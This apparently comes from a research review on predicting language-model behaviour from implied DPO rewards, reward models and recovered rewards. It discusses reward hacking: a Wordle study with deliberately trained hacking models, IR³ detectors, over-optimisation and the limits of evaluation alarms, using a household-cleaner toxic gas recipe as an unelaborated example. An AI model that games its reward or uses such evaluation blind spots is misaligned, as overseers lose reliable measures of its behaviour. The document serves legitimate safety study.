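Standard DPO did not collapse, even with three times the usual training. Its loss sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so it has little further effect once the preferred response leads by about 0.3 per token, compared with about 42 for the loss that caused the collapse. This is reassuring about collapse, but accurate ranking of stored responses is evidently still poor evidence about what a model will write. Across 17 training runs on UltraFeedback with several different losses, the runs that ranked unseen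 pairs best tended to produce the worst text, as judged by two public reward models (rank correlations of −0.78 and −0.79).

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) describes a more direct check, which measures how training changes the log-probabilities of a fixed set of texts, including unrelated, scrambled and corrupted ones. This can show that probability has moved to strange texts, but not that it has moved to a harmful response that nobody thought to include in the set.

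### A coverage alarm tested on Wordle

An evaluator can use effective sample size, which measures how much of the old data still counts after reweighting, as a warning that a candidate model has moved outside the data. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* (August 2026) tested whether such a warning also shows that a model has learned to exploit its reward. The study is exploratory and covers one model with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Each off-policy result comes from a single random seed.

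In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. Green tiles mark letters in the right place, and yellow tiles mark letters that belong elsewhere in the word. The study restricted guesses to 156 words, which made every probability ratio exact, and recorded 2,000 games by a competent model that chose a random word 15% of the time. It used these games to estimate how other models would score on a flawed reward that valued yellow tiles more than green ones.

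A model counted as reward hacking if it scored higher than the shared starting model on the flawed reward but lower on a true measure of skill that gave more credit for faster solutions. Seven attempts to produce such a model through reinforcement learning failed, so the study created reward-hacking models by training the starting model to imitate a scripted player that exploited the flaw. One of these models solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53.0% for the starting model, but took longer to solve them, so its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

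The table compares the estimates with the scores the models got when they played. A "rare guess" is one that the recorded model would make almost only when exploring at random.

| Model evaluated | Estimated score | Actual score | Effective sample size | Rare guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign change | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 64% | 5% |
| Trained on the flawed reward, not hacking | 0.396 | 0.382 | 48% | 2% |
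| Degraded | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% | 12% |
| Benign improver | 0.492 | 0.492 | 3% | 1% |
| Mild hacker | 0.321 | 0.443 | 0% | 16% |
| Hacker that solved more games | 0.507 | 0.524 | 0% | 15% |
| Severe hacker | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0% | 15% |

Under a rule set in advance, estimates with an effective sample size below 5% were to be distrusted. All the estimates above that threshold were accurate, including the one for the degraded model, so an evaluator could have rejected that model from the records alone. The effective sample size rounded to zero for every hacker evaluated, but it was also below the threshold for the benign improver, whose true score was more than double the starting model's. Two of the four distrusted estimates matched the actual score to three decimal places, though an evaluator could not have known that without running the models.

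To distinguish hacking from distance alone, the study compared one hacking model with a benign model whose weights varied about as much. It calculated six statistics from the old records, including effective sample size, and none passed its preregistered test for being specific to hacking.

The share of rare guesses did better. It was at most 5% for the benign models, 12% for the degraded one and at least 15% for the hackers. This pattern may not hold elsewhere, because all the hackers imitated similar scripted players and exploited the same flaw. A hacker that used only ordinary guesses would have a low share, but the study didn't include one.

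Even perfect value estimates would have been higher for the policies that hacked the reward in this case, because those policies did score better on the flawed reward. Detecting the hacking also required a measure of true skill.

### Reading the alarm

An alarm means that the old data can't support an estimate and that someone should run the candidate. It is weak evidence of danger, since a much better model can trigger it as easily as a worse one. With ordinary text the alarm may go off almost every time, because a response can have hundreds of tokens, whereas a Wordle game has at most six moves. Landesberg and Narayan found effective sample sizes below 1% after changing only the system prompt.

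The estimate can be more misleading when a behavior is missing from the records. Suppose the old records in the cleaners example contain only helpful answers and refusals, and the candidate gives the recipe 90% of the time. The candidate makes both recorded responses much rarer, but by fairly similar factors, so the weights are fairly even and the effective sample size is 86%. The estimated rate of harm is zero because no recorded response is harmful.

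The average weight would expose this problem. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.10, because the other 90% of the candidate's probability is on a response that the records lack. Estimators that divide by the total weight, like the one behind the Wordle estimates, discard this clue. (The random guesses in the Wordle records gave every word some chance of appearing, which prevented the problem there. Few developers would want a chatbot to give random answers to its users.)

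The average weight is much less useful for detecting rare failures. If the candidate gives an unrecorded response once in 1,000 times, the average weight drops from 1 to 0.999. If the weights vary as much as the ideal tuned model's, an evaluator would need about 720,000 stored responses to measure the average with a standard error of 0.0005, half the size of that drop. Sampling the candidate 3,000 times would give a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once.

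## How implied rewards perform on unfamiliar responses and under optimisation

A coverage check can show that the preference data lack the responses a candidate model gives, but not how well the implied reward generalises to them. To test that directly, researchers take pairs of responses from outside the training data and count how often the better response gets the higher implied reward. For comparison, they train an explicit reward model on the same preferences, starting from the same language model.

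Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared implied rewards with explicit reward models, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one preference data set at a time, then tested on held-out pairs from that set and on pairs from five others. The two kinds of reward performed about equally well on the held-out pairs, where the explicit model did better in 52% of experiments. On the other data sets, the explicit model did better in over 90%. The implied rewards lost 3% accuracy on average, and 7% in the worst case, across five settings where the test data differed from the training data.

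A loss of 3% mattered when Lin and colleagues used each reward to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implied one.

### New wording and new subjects

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, separated changes in wording from changes in subject. They trained six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, three times each as an explicit reward model and three times each as an implied one.

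In the first setting, the researchers trained on UltraFeedback, a set of general chat comparisons. To change the wording without changing the meaning, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase every test response or translate it into French or Spanish. To change the subject, they used two sets of mathematics problems and one of code. In the second setting, they trained on one of the mathematics sets, then used the other as the change of wording and chat and code as the change of subject.

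| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | New subject | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | New subject | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The mathematics rows contain the clearest evidence that implied rewards depend on wording. The implied reward was almost perfect on problems from its own source but close to guessing on another set of mathematics problems, while the explicit reward's accuracy did not drop.

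The chat rows are more ambiguous. Razin and colleagues describe implied rewards as less robust to new wording, and they were indeed less accurate there. But they were already well behind on the original wording, and rewording cost them 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for the explicit rewards. In this setting the implied reward started lower and didn't fall faster. (The gap on the original wording also contradicts the draw that Lin and colleagues found, and it isn't clear why.)

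The advantage reversed when reward models trained on chat were tested on mathematics and code. The implied reward was right 72.0% of the time, about ten percentage points more than the explicit reward and seven more than its own score on chat. So an evaluator who expects users to bring new subjects can't assume that an explicit reward model is the safer choice. The result also fits Yuan and colleagues' experiments, in which log-ratios helped identify correct solutions to mathematics problems.

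In the second setting, however, where training was on mathematics and the new subjects were chat and code, both kinds of reward did barely better than guessing, so the implied reward's lead of 1.2 points means little. Lin and colleagues also tested a change of subject, from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, and the implied reward did worse there. Razin and colleagues leave open why implied rewards sometimes do better. One possibility is that the right and wrong solutions in the test pairs also differ in format or length, which a score sensitive to individual tokens could pick up.

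*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, tests whether a reward favours the response a particular user wants. Zhou and Li wrote four responses in different styles to each of 1,097 tasks, then wrote prompts that each made one of the four the right choice. Among Tülu 3 models with 8 billion parameters, an explicit reward model picked the right response from a pair 62.7% of the time, and the implied reward of a DPO-tuned model did so 55.4% of the time. The endogenous reward, which needs no preference tuning of its own, reached 61.3% with a different language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

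The implied reward scored 55.0% on the benchmark's safety prompts, but this score is weak evidence of how well it recognises harm. Zhou and Li used only harmless requests that look alarming, such as one for a definition of armed robbery, and all four responses were meant to be acceptable.

### Why wording affects the implied reward

The two kinds of reward differ only in how they turn a network's internal state into a number. An explicit reward model reads the state once, after the whole response, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights. If h is the state after some new response, and h⁺ and h⁻ are the states after the preferred and rejected responses in a training pair, then one small training step changes the new response's reward in proportion to

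h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

The words of the new response affect its reward only through its state, h. Two responses with the same meaning tend to have similar states, so a step that raises the reward of one will usually raise the reward of the other.

An implied reward is computed from token probabilities, and each token in the vocabulary has its own weights. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 40% and "No" 20%, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". With β = 1, a small training step that raises the implied reward of "Yes" by 0.008 lowers the implied reward of "No" by 0.012. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the step also lowers the implied reward of "Sure" by 0.002, even though "Sure" means the same as "Yes". The implied reward of any other word outside the pair would fall by the same amount, whatever the word meant.

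This calculation assumes that training changes only the final weights and keeps the internal states fixed. Under that assumption, Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses, an implied reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50% when it ranks two words that are missing from the training data. An explicit reward can rank them correctly if the internal states are well organised.

Real training also changes the internal states, so the researchers tested the prediction without assuming those states stay fixed. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implied reward was right only about 2% of the time, meaning it almost always preferred disagreement.

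Implied rewards also follow response length, another surface feature. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that length predicted implied reward much better in a model with 1 billion parameters than in models with 2.8 or 6.9 billion. That is some reason to expect larger models to do better, though nobody in these studies tested sensitivity to wording in a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

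The agreement experiment gives evaluators reason to be cautious about stored examples. Suppose the preference data in the cleaners example contain one version of the toxic gas recipe, and training lowers its implied reward to −3.70. A reworded recipe could still have a higher implied reward than a reworded warning.

### Recognising a good answer without being able to give one

Some researchers had suggested instead that implied rewards are weak because a DPO-tuned model has to write responses as well as score them. Writing a correct answer is often harder than recognising one, so the model's scores would suffer if it had to learn to write correct answers in order to recognise them.

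Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is believed to be very hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, its implied reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. But the same model didn't produce any valid routes when asked to write them, even for the networks in its training data.

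So the model had learned to check routes without learning to find them. They also prove that this is possible in general. To score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one, a model never needs to make correct answers more than exp(δ/β) times as likely as before. With δ and β both equal to 1, that factor is 2.7. If the reference model finds a valid route once in a billion attempts, the tuned model could score every route correctly and still need about 370 million attempts to write a valid one.

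The researchers also ruled out two other explanations. Explicit rewards still outperformed implied rewards when the explicit rewards used the internal states at every token instead of only the last, and when the formula for implied rewards left out the reference model.

A model could rank every safe response above every unsafe one and still give mostly unsafe responses, if its safe responses were rare enough before tuning.

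### Low error, high regret

Ranking accuracy has another weakness, for both implied and explicit rewards. It counts errors on a fixed set of pairs, but training a policy to maximise a reward favours the responses with the highest scores, which causes the same overestimation as in offline reinforcement learning.

The cleaners example shows how bad this can get. The learned reward there is right except that it gives the toxic gas recipe 3 instead of −3. The reference model writes the recipe only 1% of the time, so the average error over its responses is 0.06. The learned reward also correctly ranks 95.9% of pairs of different responses drawn from the reference model.

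Suppose a developer uses this reward for *best-of-n sampling*, which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest score.

| n | How often the recipe wins | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.19 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 2.27 | −1.54 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.00 | −3.00 |

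The learned reward keeps rising down the table. The true reward improves slightly, peaking at n = 3, then falls to the worst possible value. Even at that peak, the harm is worse than at n = 1, because the recipe appears three times as often.

*Regret* measures the damage. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, define it as

regret = (best J − J(π)) / (best J − worst J)

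Here J is the average true reward, and "best" and "worst" refer to policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model. Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. In the example, with no limit on the KL divergence, a policy that maximises the learned reward has a regret of 1.

Even a very small average error in the learned reward doesn't guarantee low regret unless something also limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. If the reference model wrote the recipe only once in 100,000 responses, the average error would be 0.00006, but a policy that maximised the learned reward would still always give the recipe. Best-of-1,000 sampling, which limits that movement, would choose it about 1% of the time.

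A reward can also rank every response correctly and barely change a model's behaviour. Suppose it scores the helpful answer 0.02, the refusal 0.01 and the recipe 0. Its accuracy is 100%, because accuracy ignores the size of the gaps, but a model ideally tuned on it with β = 1 would still give the recipe 0.98% of the time, about 40 times the rate under the true reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training can be arbitrarily slow, even with a perfectly accurate reward, if the reward barely separates the responses the model is likely to give. The same reward can separate one model's responses well and another's badly, so its usefulness depends on the model being trained.

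Real rewards are less extreme than these examples. To measure the link between accuracy and regret, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and optimised a language model for each of the other nine. Accuracy predicted how much of the possible improvement the language model achieved, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, which changes the model more. But reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results.

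The rank correlation between accuracy and results also depended on the test prompts. On safety prompts, it was 0.69 for best-of-n sampling and 0.53 for PPO, compared with 0.61 and 0.15 on mathematics. Surprisingly, sampling the test responses from the model to be optimised didn't consistently help, but using more responses per prompt did. The experiment may understate the problem because the flipped labels were random. Real labellers can share a bias, and a policy can exploit a consistent error more easily than scattered ones.

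*RewardBench 2* (2025) found something similar with public reward models. Those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good models after PPO. Results were significantly worse when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even for reward models at the top of the benchmark.

### Over-optimisation

The rise and fall of the true reward in the best-of-n table is an example of over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of it in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores, and then scored the results with the large model.

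With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the size of the reward model (this β is unrelated to the one in DPO). The gain given by the first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

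Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall in true reward. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to get the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

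Simple random error can't explain the fall in true reward. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, then a response that scores 2 above average has an expected true reward 1 above average. The true reward therefore still rises with the learned one, at half the rate. For it to fall, the errors must be of a different kind, like the one that badly overrated the recipe.

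DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern. They tuned Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two similar methods, using seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human ones. Win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In many runs with a loose KL constraint, the model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO, one of the two methods similar to DPO.

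In the same experiments, the accuracy of the implied reward had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models were better at both, and the relation disappeared among models of the same size. This is the most direct evidence against using an implied reward's accuracy to predict how a model will behave, because the reward and the behaviour came from the same model. The training loss predicted the win rate no better than the accuracy did.

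Recent work has asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that with M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average true reward can improve by no more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across responses, and p is the share of all responses relevant to a given prompt. The bound holds for any method of learning from the comparisons. It treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so it leaves out most of the information a language model has learned about similar texts.

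Because of the logarithm, adding data raises the limit slowly. Even if p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. A million comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 14, and a larger divergence adds risk without increasing the possible gain. The DPO-tuned summarisation model that Song and colleagues measured had a KL divergence of 69.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best true reward depends on the amount of training data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on M of its choices, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best true reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, which explained 95% to 99% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M or its square root fitted much worse.

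Those best results came from trying many values of n and keeping the one with the highest true reward, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) similarly notes that with best-of-n sampling, it may be impossible to know when over-optimisation begins, especially for a single prompt. It also proves that the best guarantee for this method improves slowly as the reward gets more accurate. Cutting the reward's typical error to an eighth cuts the guaranteed maximum shortfall only to a quarter.

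### The missing comparison with deployment

These experiments measure ranking accuracy, win rates or the score from a larger reward model. None of them compares implied rewards with how often a model misbehaves in real use. A win rate is a poor substitute for that frequency, because a model can win most comparisons and still occasionally give a dangerous answer.

A developer with the right records could make the comparison. OpenAI, for example, has real rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and could calculate how the probability of stored examples of each kind changed from one model to the next. If implied rewards are useful for prediction, examples of lying about tools should have become more probable, since the real rate tripled, and examples of the model saying it is being evaluated should have become less probable. The test would need many wordings of each misbehaviour,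 including some that neither model wrote, to show whether the scores track the behaviour or only the stored wordings.

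## Whether a model's objective can be recovered from its behaviour

An implied reward is a single number with no indication of how reliable it is. Some researchers also assume that tuning gives a model an objective, but they treat the objective as unknown and estimate it from what the model writes. This approach is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it also underlies the endogenous reward. It can produce a range of rewards that fit the evidence, so an evaluator can see how uncertain the estimate is.

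The evaluator has to assume something about how a reward leads to behaviour. For language models the usual assumption is the one behind DPO, that tuning multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward / β). Suppose an evaluator puts the household cleaners question to the reference model and the ideal tuned model, and gets one helpful answer and one refusal. The probability that the tuned model wrote the helpful answer is

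(0.807 × 0.39) / (0.807 × 0.39 + 0.193 × 0.60) = 0.73

The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same probability for the true reward gap of 1. So an evaluator with many such pairs can recover the gap by treating the tuned model's response as the preferred one. This requires only samples, so it also works for models whose probabilities outsiders can't see.

The result is another estimate of the log-ratio between the two models, and it still leaves each prompt's constant undetermined. Because it comes from a separate scoring model, it may generalise differently from the implied reward. The log-ratio also describes only what tuning changed. It would be zero for the toxic gas recipe if both models gave the recipe equally often, whether that was rarely or almost always.

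### An early attempt on toxicity

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tuned two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then tried to recover that reward by freezing the language model and training one linear layer on its internal state to score non-toxic text above toxic text.

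The recovered rewards classified 84.2% of sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, but results in an appendix imply lower figures. On 500 test comments, half of them toxic, the smaller model's reward correctly classified 50% of the toxic comments and 99.2% of the others, or 74.6% overall. The same calculation gives 84.6% for the larger model.

Both sets of figures measure agreement with human labels, although the aim was to recover the classifier. The larger model's reward agreed with the classifier on only 72% of the test comments. In 14.6% of cases, the recovered reward was right about the toxicity and the classifier was wrong. Those cases are errors in an account of what the model was trained to do, even though they would be improvements in a toxicity filter. They probably occurred because the main experiment appears to have used human-labelled comments in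 place of a perfectly tuned model's output. When the experiment was instead run on output from models that tuning had barely changed, the smaller model's reward classified every test comment as non-toxic.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found the ambiguity that theory predicts. They kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of training on the smaller model, and eight of these classified text about equally well but assigned quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly gave credit for non-toxic text. They see this as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task, but it is a problem for an evaluator, because rewards that classify the test comments similarly may classify other kinds of text differently.

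### A distribution over rewards

Several of the same researchers tried to measure this ambiguity. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, had a baseline model and a copy tuned against a toxicity classifier continue the same prompts, for about 20 tokens each. The reward of a continuation o is a weighted sum θ · φ(o), where φ(o) is the average of the language model's internal states over the text. For a tuned continuation o⁺ and a baseline one o⁻, the probability that the tuned one scores higher is

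σ(α θ · [φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)])

where α is a fixed constant. Before seeing any pairs, the method assumes that each weight in θ has a normal distribution around zero. Bayes' rule combines this assumption with the pairs to give a *posterior*, a probability distribution over the weights. The exact posterior is too hard to compute, so the researchers approximate it with a separate normal distribution for each weight. They process the pairs in five rounds, and each round starts from the previous round's posterior.

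| Measure, on the toxicity task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| AUC for toxic against non-toxic text | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 4.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Calibration error, single texts | 9.4 points | 5.2 points |
| Log-determinant of the posterior | −897 | −1,285 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency, in percentage points. An error of about five points is good for comparing texts, but it is much larger than the rate of a behaviour that occurs 35 times per 100,000, which is 0.035%.

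The log-determinant measures the volume of weights that remain plausible, so a lower value means the weights are more tightly constrained. For the smaller model it was −196 after single-round fitting and −897 after five rounds, which Bou and colleagues call a dramatic reduction in ambiguity. If the reward has 2,048 weights, the width of this model's internal state, the standard deviation of a typical weight fell by only about 16%. Accuracy on pairs didn't improve (76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five). The larger model's lower log-determinant is also misleading, because that model has twice as many weights and its posterior is slightly wider per weight.

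A more basic objection to using contraction as evidence is that every pair adds precision to the weights under this formula, so the posterior has to tighten in each round if the fitting works properly. It would tighten even if someone had assigned the labels "tuned" and "baseline" by tossing a coin.

The uncertainty is more useful as a warning about unfamiliar text. The variance of a continuation's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with its distance from the training data. Part of this correlation is true by construction, because the variance of a linear reward is a weighted sum of squared features, which is a kind of distance. In another test, the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect which continuations came from them. The variance detected these with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the average recovered reward and 0.55 to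 0.58 for a toxicity classifier. The toxicity classifier was a weak baseline because it isn't designed to find stray keywords. Distance from the training data would have been a stronger baseline, and it can be computed without a reward.

Finally, they used the recovered reward to tune the baseline model again. Tuning with the true reward had cut the share of toxic continuations from 12–26% to 2% or less for most models. For Llama-3.2-1B, the reward recovered after two or more rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true one. Tuning with the first round's reward produced fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoid toxic words only because they have almost no content. Retuning is a useful check because classification scores could easily miss this flaw.

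### Recovering a reward to find hacking

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a recovered reward to look for reward hacking. For each prompt they take one response from the tuned model and four from the baseline, and train a separate network R to pick out the tuned one:

P(response i is the tuned one) = exp(R(x, yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(R(x, yⱼ))

The normalising sum cancels, as in DPO, but here the baseline probabilities cancel as well, so this too requires only samples.

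The researchers tested recovery by tuning Llama-2-7B against five known reward models in turn. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of at least 0.89 between the recovered and true rewards in every case, but the detailed results are slightly lower, with rank correlations from 0.81 to 0.89 and ordinary correlations from 0.86 to 0.91. The two rewards ranked 84% to 88% of pairs the same way. Recovery improved with more data up to about 50,000 pairs and then levelled off.

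The researchers next break the recovered reward into parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's internal state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The reward is a linear function of that state, so each active feature adds a definite amount to the reward or subtracts one from it. The researchers then collect known examples of a hack and select the features whose contribution to the reward is positive and at least two standard deviations above normal on those examples.

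For a model that had learned to write at excessive length, this picked out 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement and unnecessary caveats. For one that refused too often, it picked out 19, including stock refusals and hedging. The total contribution of the selected features then served as a hacking score. Over three kinds of hacking, this score separated hacked responses from others with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.91. The training reward itself managed 0.68 to 0.72, and simple rules designed for each kind managed 0.58 to 0.79. (The paper also offers four ways to retrain the model against the selected features, the best of which cut refusals of harmless prompts from 23.4% to 8.2%.)

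The method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hack it is meant to detect. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use on unanticipated hacks, which evaluators have most reason to fear before release. For example, an auditor would have had to know about calculator hacking already to test GPT-5.1 for it with this method.

Even for a known hack, an AUC of 0.91 is low for finding rare cases. If hacked and ordinary responses both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, a threshold that catches half the hacks also flags 2.9% of ordinary responses. At 35 hacks per 100,000 responses, the evaluator would catch about 18 hacks and wrongly flag about 2,900 ordinary responses.

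### Recovering a reward is not forecasting behaviour

These experiments show that a known training reward leaves a recognisable trace in a model's output, which a fairly simple method can find. This could help an outsider work out what a developer had trained a model to do. But most of the tests use prompts similar to those used to recover the reward.

Retraining a model on the recovered reward doesn't establish that the reward is the original objective. If a reward separates the tuned model's text from the baseline's, optimising the baseline for it with the same KL penalty should produce a model similar to the tuned one. Beigi and colleagues found this, with retrained models winning 46% to 49% of comparisons against the originals. But DPO on the same kind of data, with no separate reward, produced a slightly closer copy. Good retraining results therefore show that the recovered reward contains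 enough information to imitate the model on familiar prompts.

An evaluator could also reproduce the model's behaviour exactly by running it. Recovering a reward from 50,000 pairs requires 50,000 responses from the candidate model. If those responses came from realistic conversations, about 18 of them would show a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 35 per 100,000. The recovered reward would therefore be useful as a forecast only if it predicted behaviour on prompts that nobody had sampled.

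There is some evidence that inferred preferences can predict new choices within one setting. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), preferences inferred from models' choices predicted held-out choices better than the preferences the models had been instructed to have. This advantage shrank but remained when the analysis allowed for imperfect decisions. The evidence is less consistent across settings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes earlier work in which models' measured preferences predicted their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

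### When a posterior is narrow and still wrong

A posterior describes uncertainty about the weights if the assumptions behind the model are correct. It doesn't include the chance that they are wrong.

Suppose an evaluator audits the ideal tuned model on harmless household questions, where it answers and refuses in the usual proportions and nothing dangerous comes up. The recovered reward has a single feature, whether the response answers the question. After 10,000 pairs of one answer and one refusal, its weight is 1.00 with a standard error of 0.02. To forecast the model's response to the cleaners question, the evaluator multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the recovered reward and rescales them. The toxic gas recipe also answers the question, so it scores 1.00, the same as the helpful answer.

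The forecast is 1,327 recipes per 100,000 responses, with a 95% interval from 1,316 to 1,338. The true number is 25. Another model might behave identically on the harmless questions but give the recipe 10% of the time, and its forecast would also be 1,327. More pairs of the same kind would narrow the interval without moving it towards either model's true rate.

Suppose the model has a second feature, which records whether a response contains dangerous instructions. This feature is zero in every pair, so the data leave its weight at the starting assumption, say a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The uncertainty in the recipe's score rises from 0.02 to 1.00. A flag for unfamiliar text adds this kind of warning to an implied reward, which would otherwise give a number here without one. The new interval runs from about 190 to 8,700 per 100,000 and still excludes both 25 and 10,000, because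 its width comes from the starting assumption. The evaluator should therefore treat the flag as a reason to sample the candidate on such prompts, and shouldn't use the interval as a forecast.

The flag works only if the features capture what is new. The Alignment Auditor computes its features from the continuation alone, so "Yes, that's fine" gets the same reward and the same uncertainty whether the user asked about mixing bleach with water or with ammonia. The evaluator also cannot flag anything until there is a continuation.

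The approximation can also hide uncertainty. Suppose tuning made a model's text both less insulting and shorter. The pairs then can't show which change the reward favours, so a higher weight on one can make up for a lower weight on the other. The audit is supposed to measure this ambiguity, but the approximation can't represent it because it gives each weight a separate distribution. If the two weights have a correlation of −0.9 in the true posterior, the approximation makes each standard deviation less than half its true size.

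Extra constraints can also rule out the true reward. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) give more weight to pairs that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They prove that this shrinks the set of rewards that fit, but not that the true reward stays in the set. In the cleaners example, the tuned model is the one that refuses in 27% of the pairs where one model gives the helpful answer and the other refuses. A method that treats these pairs as mistakes to correct will push the recovered reward away from the true one.

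Their results suggest that a recovered reward can be better for classifying and training while being a worse description of the objective. The version that found difficult pairs without labels had the best AUC, 0.922 compared with 0.885 for the standard method. But it was further from the true reward, with a distance of 0.822 compared with 0.709 after adjusting for scale and zero point. The paper's text describes this version as the most faithful, which is inconsistent with the distances it reports. Retraining with a reward from their method left about 6% toxicity, compared with 9% for the standard method and 4% for the true reward.

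The assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour also matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that for a wide class of such assumptions, two very different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. A small departure from the assumed behaviour, or a small sampling error, can therefore cause a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, if the reference model gives some response 1% of the time, a slight reward for it might raise the rate to 1.05% and a slight penalty might lower it to 0.95%. Telling either rate from 1% takes around 160,000 responses. The difference hardly matters on that prompt, but getting the sign of the reward wrong could matter a great deal if the evaluator uses it to predict behaviour where more is at stake.

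These are worst-case results. Not knowing β does no harm if the evaluator only wants to know which policies the reward favours. But when an agent takes a series of actions, being even slightly wrong about how much it discounts future rewards, or about how its actions affect the world, can remove any guarantee that the recovered reward is close to the true one. The audits above avoid both problems by treating each response as a single action, so their success is weaker evidence about agents.

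*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists conditions under which experiments could in principle identify an agent's goal. The observer must see everything relevant and be able to design the agent's environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments. According to the paper, these conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents. An evaluator who could assume perfect generalisation would also have much less need to forecast how the model will behave in deployment.
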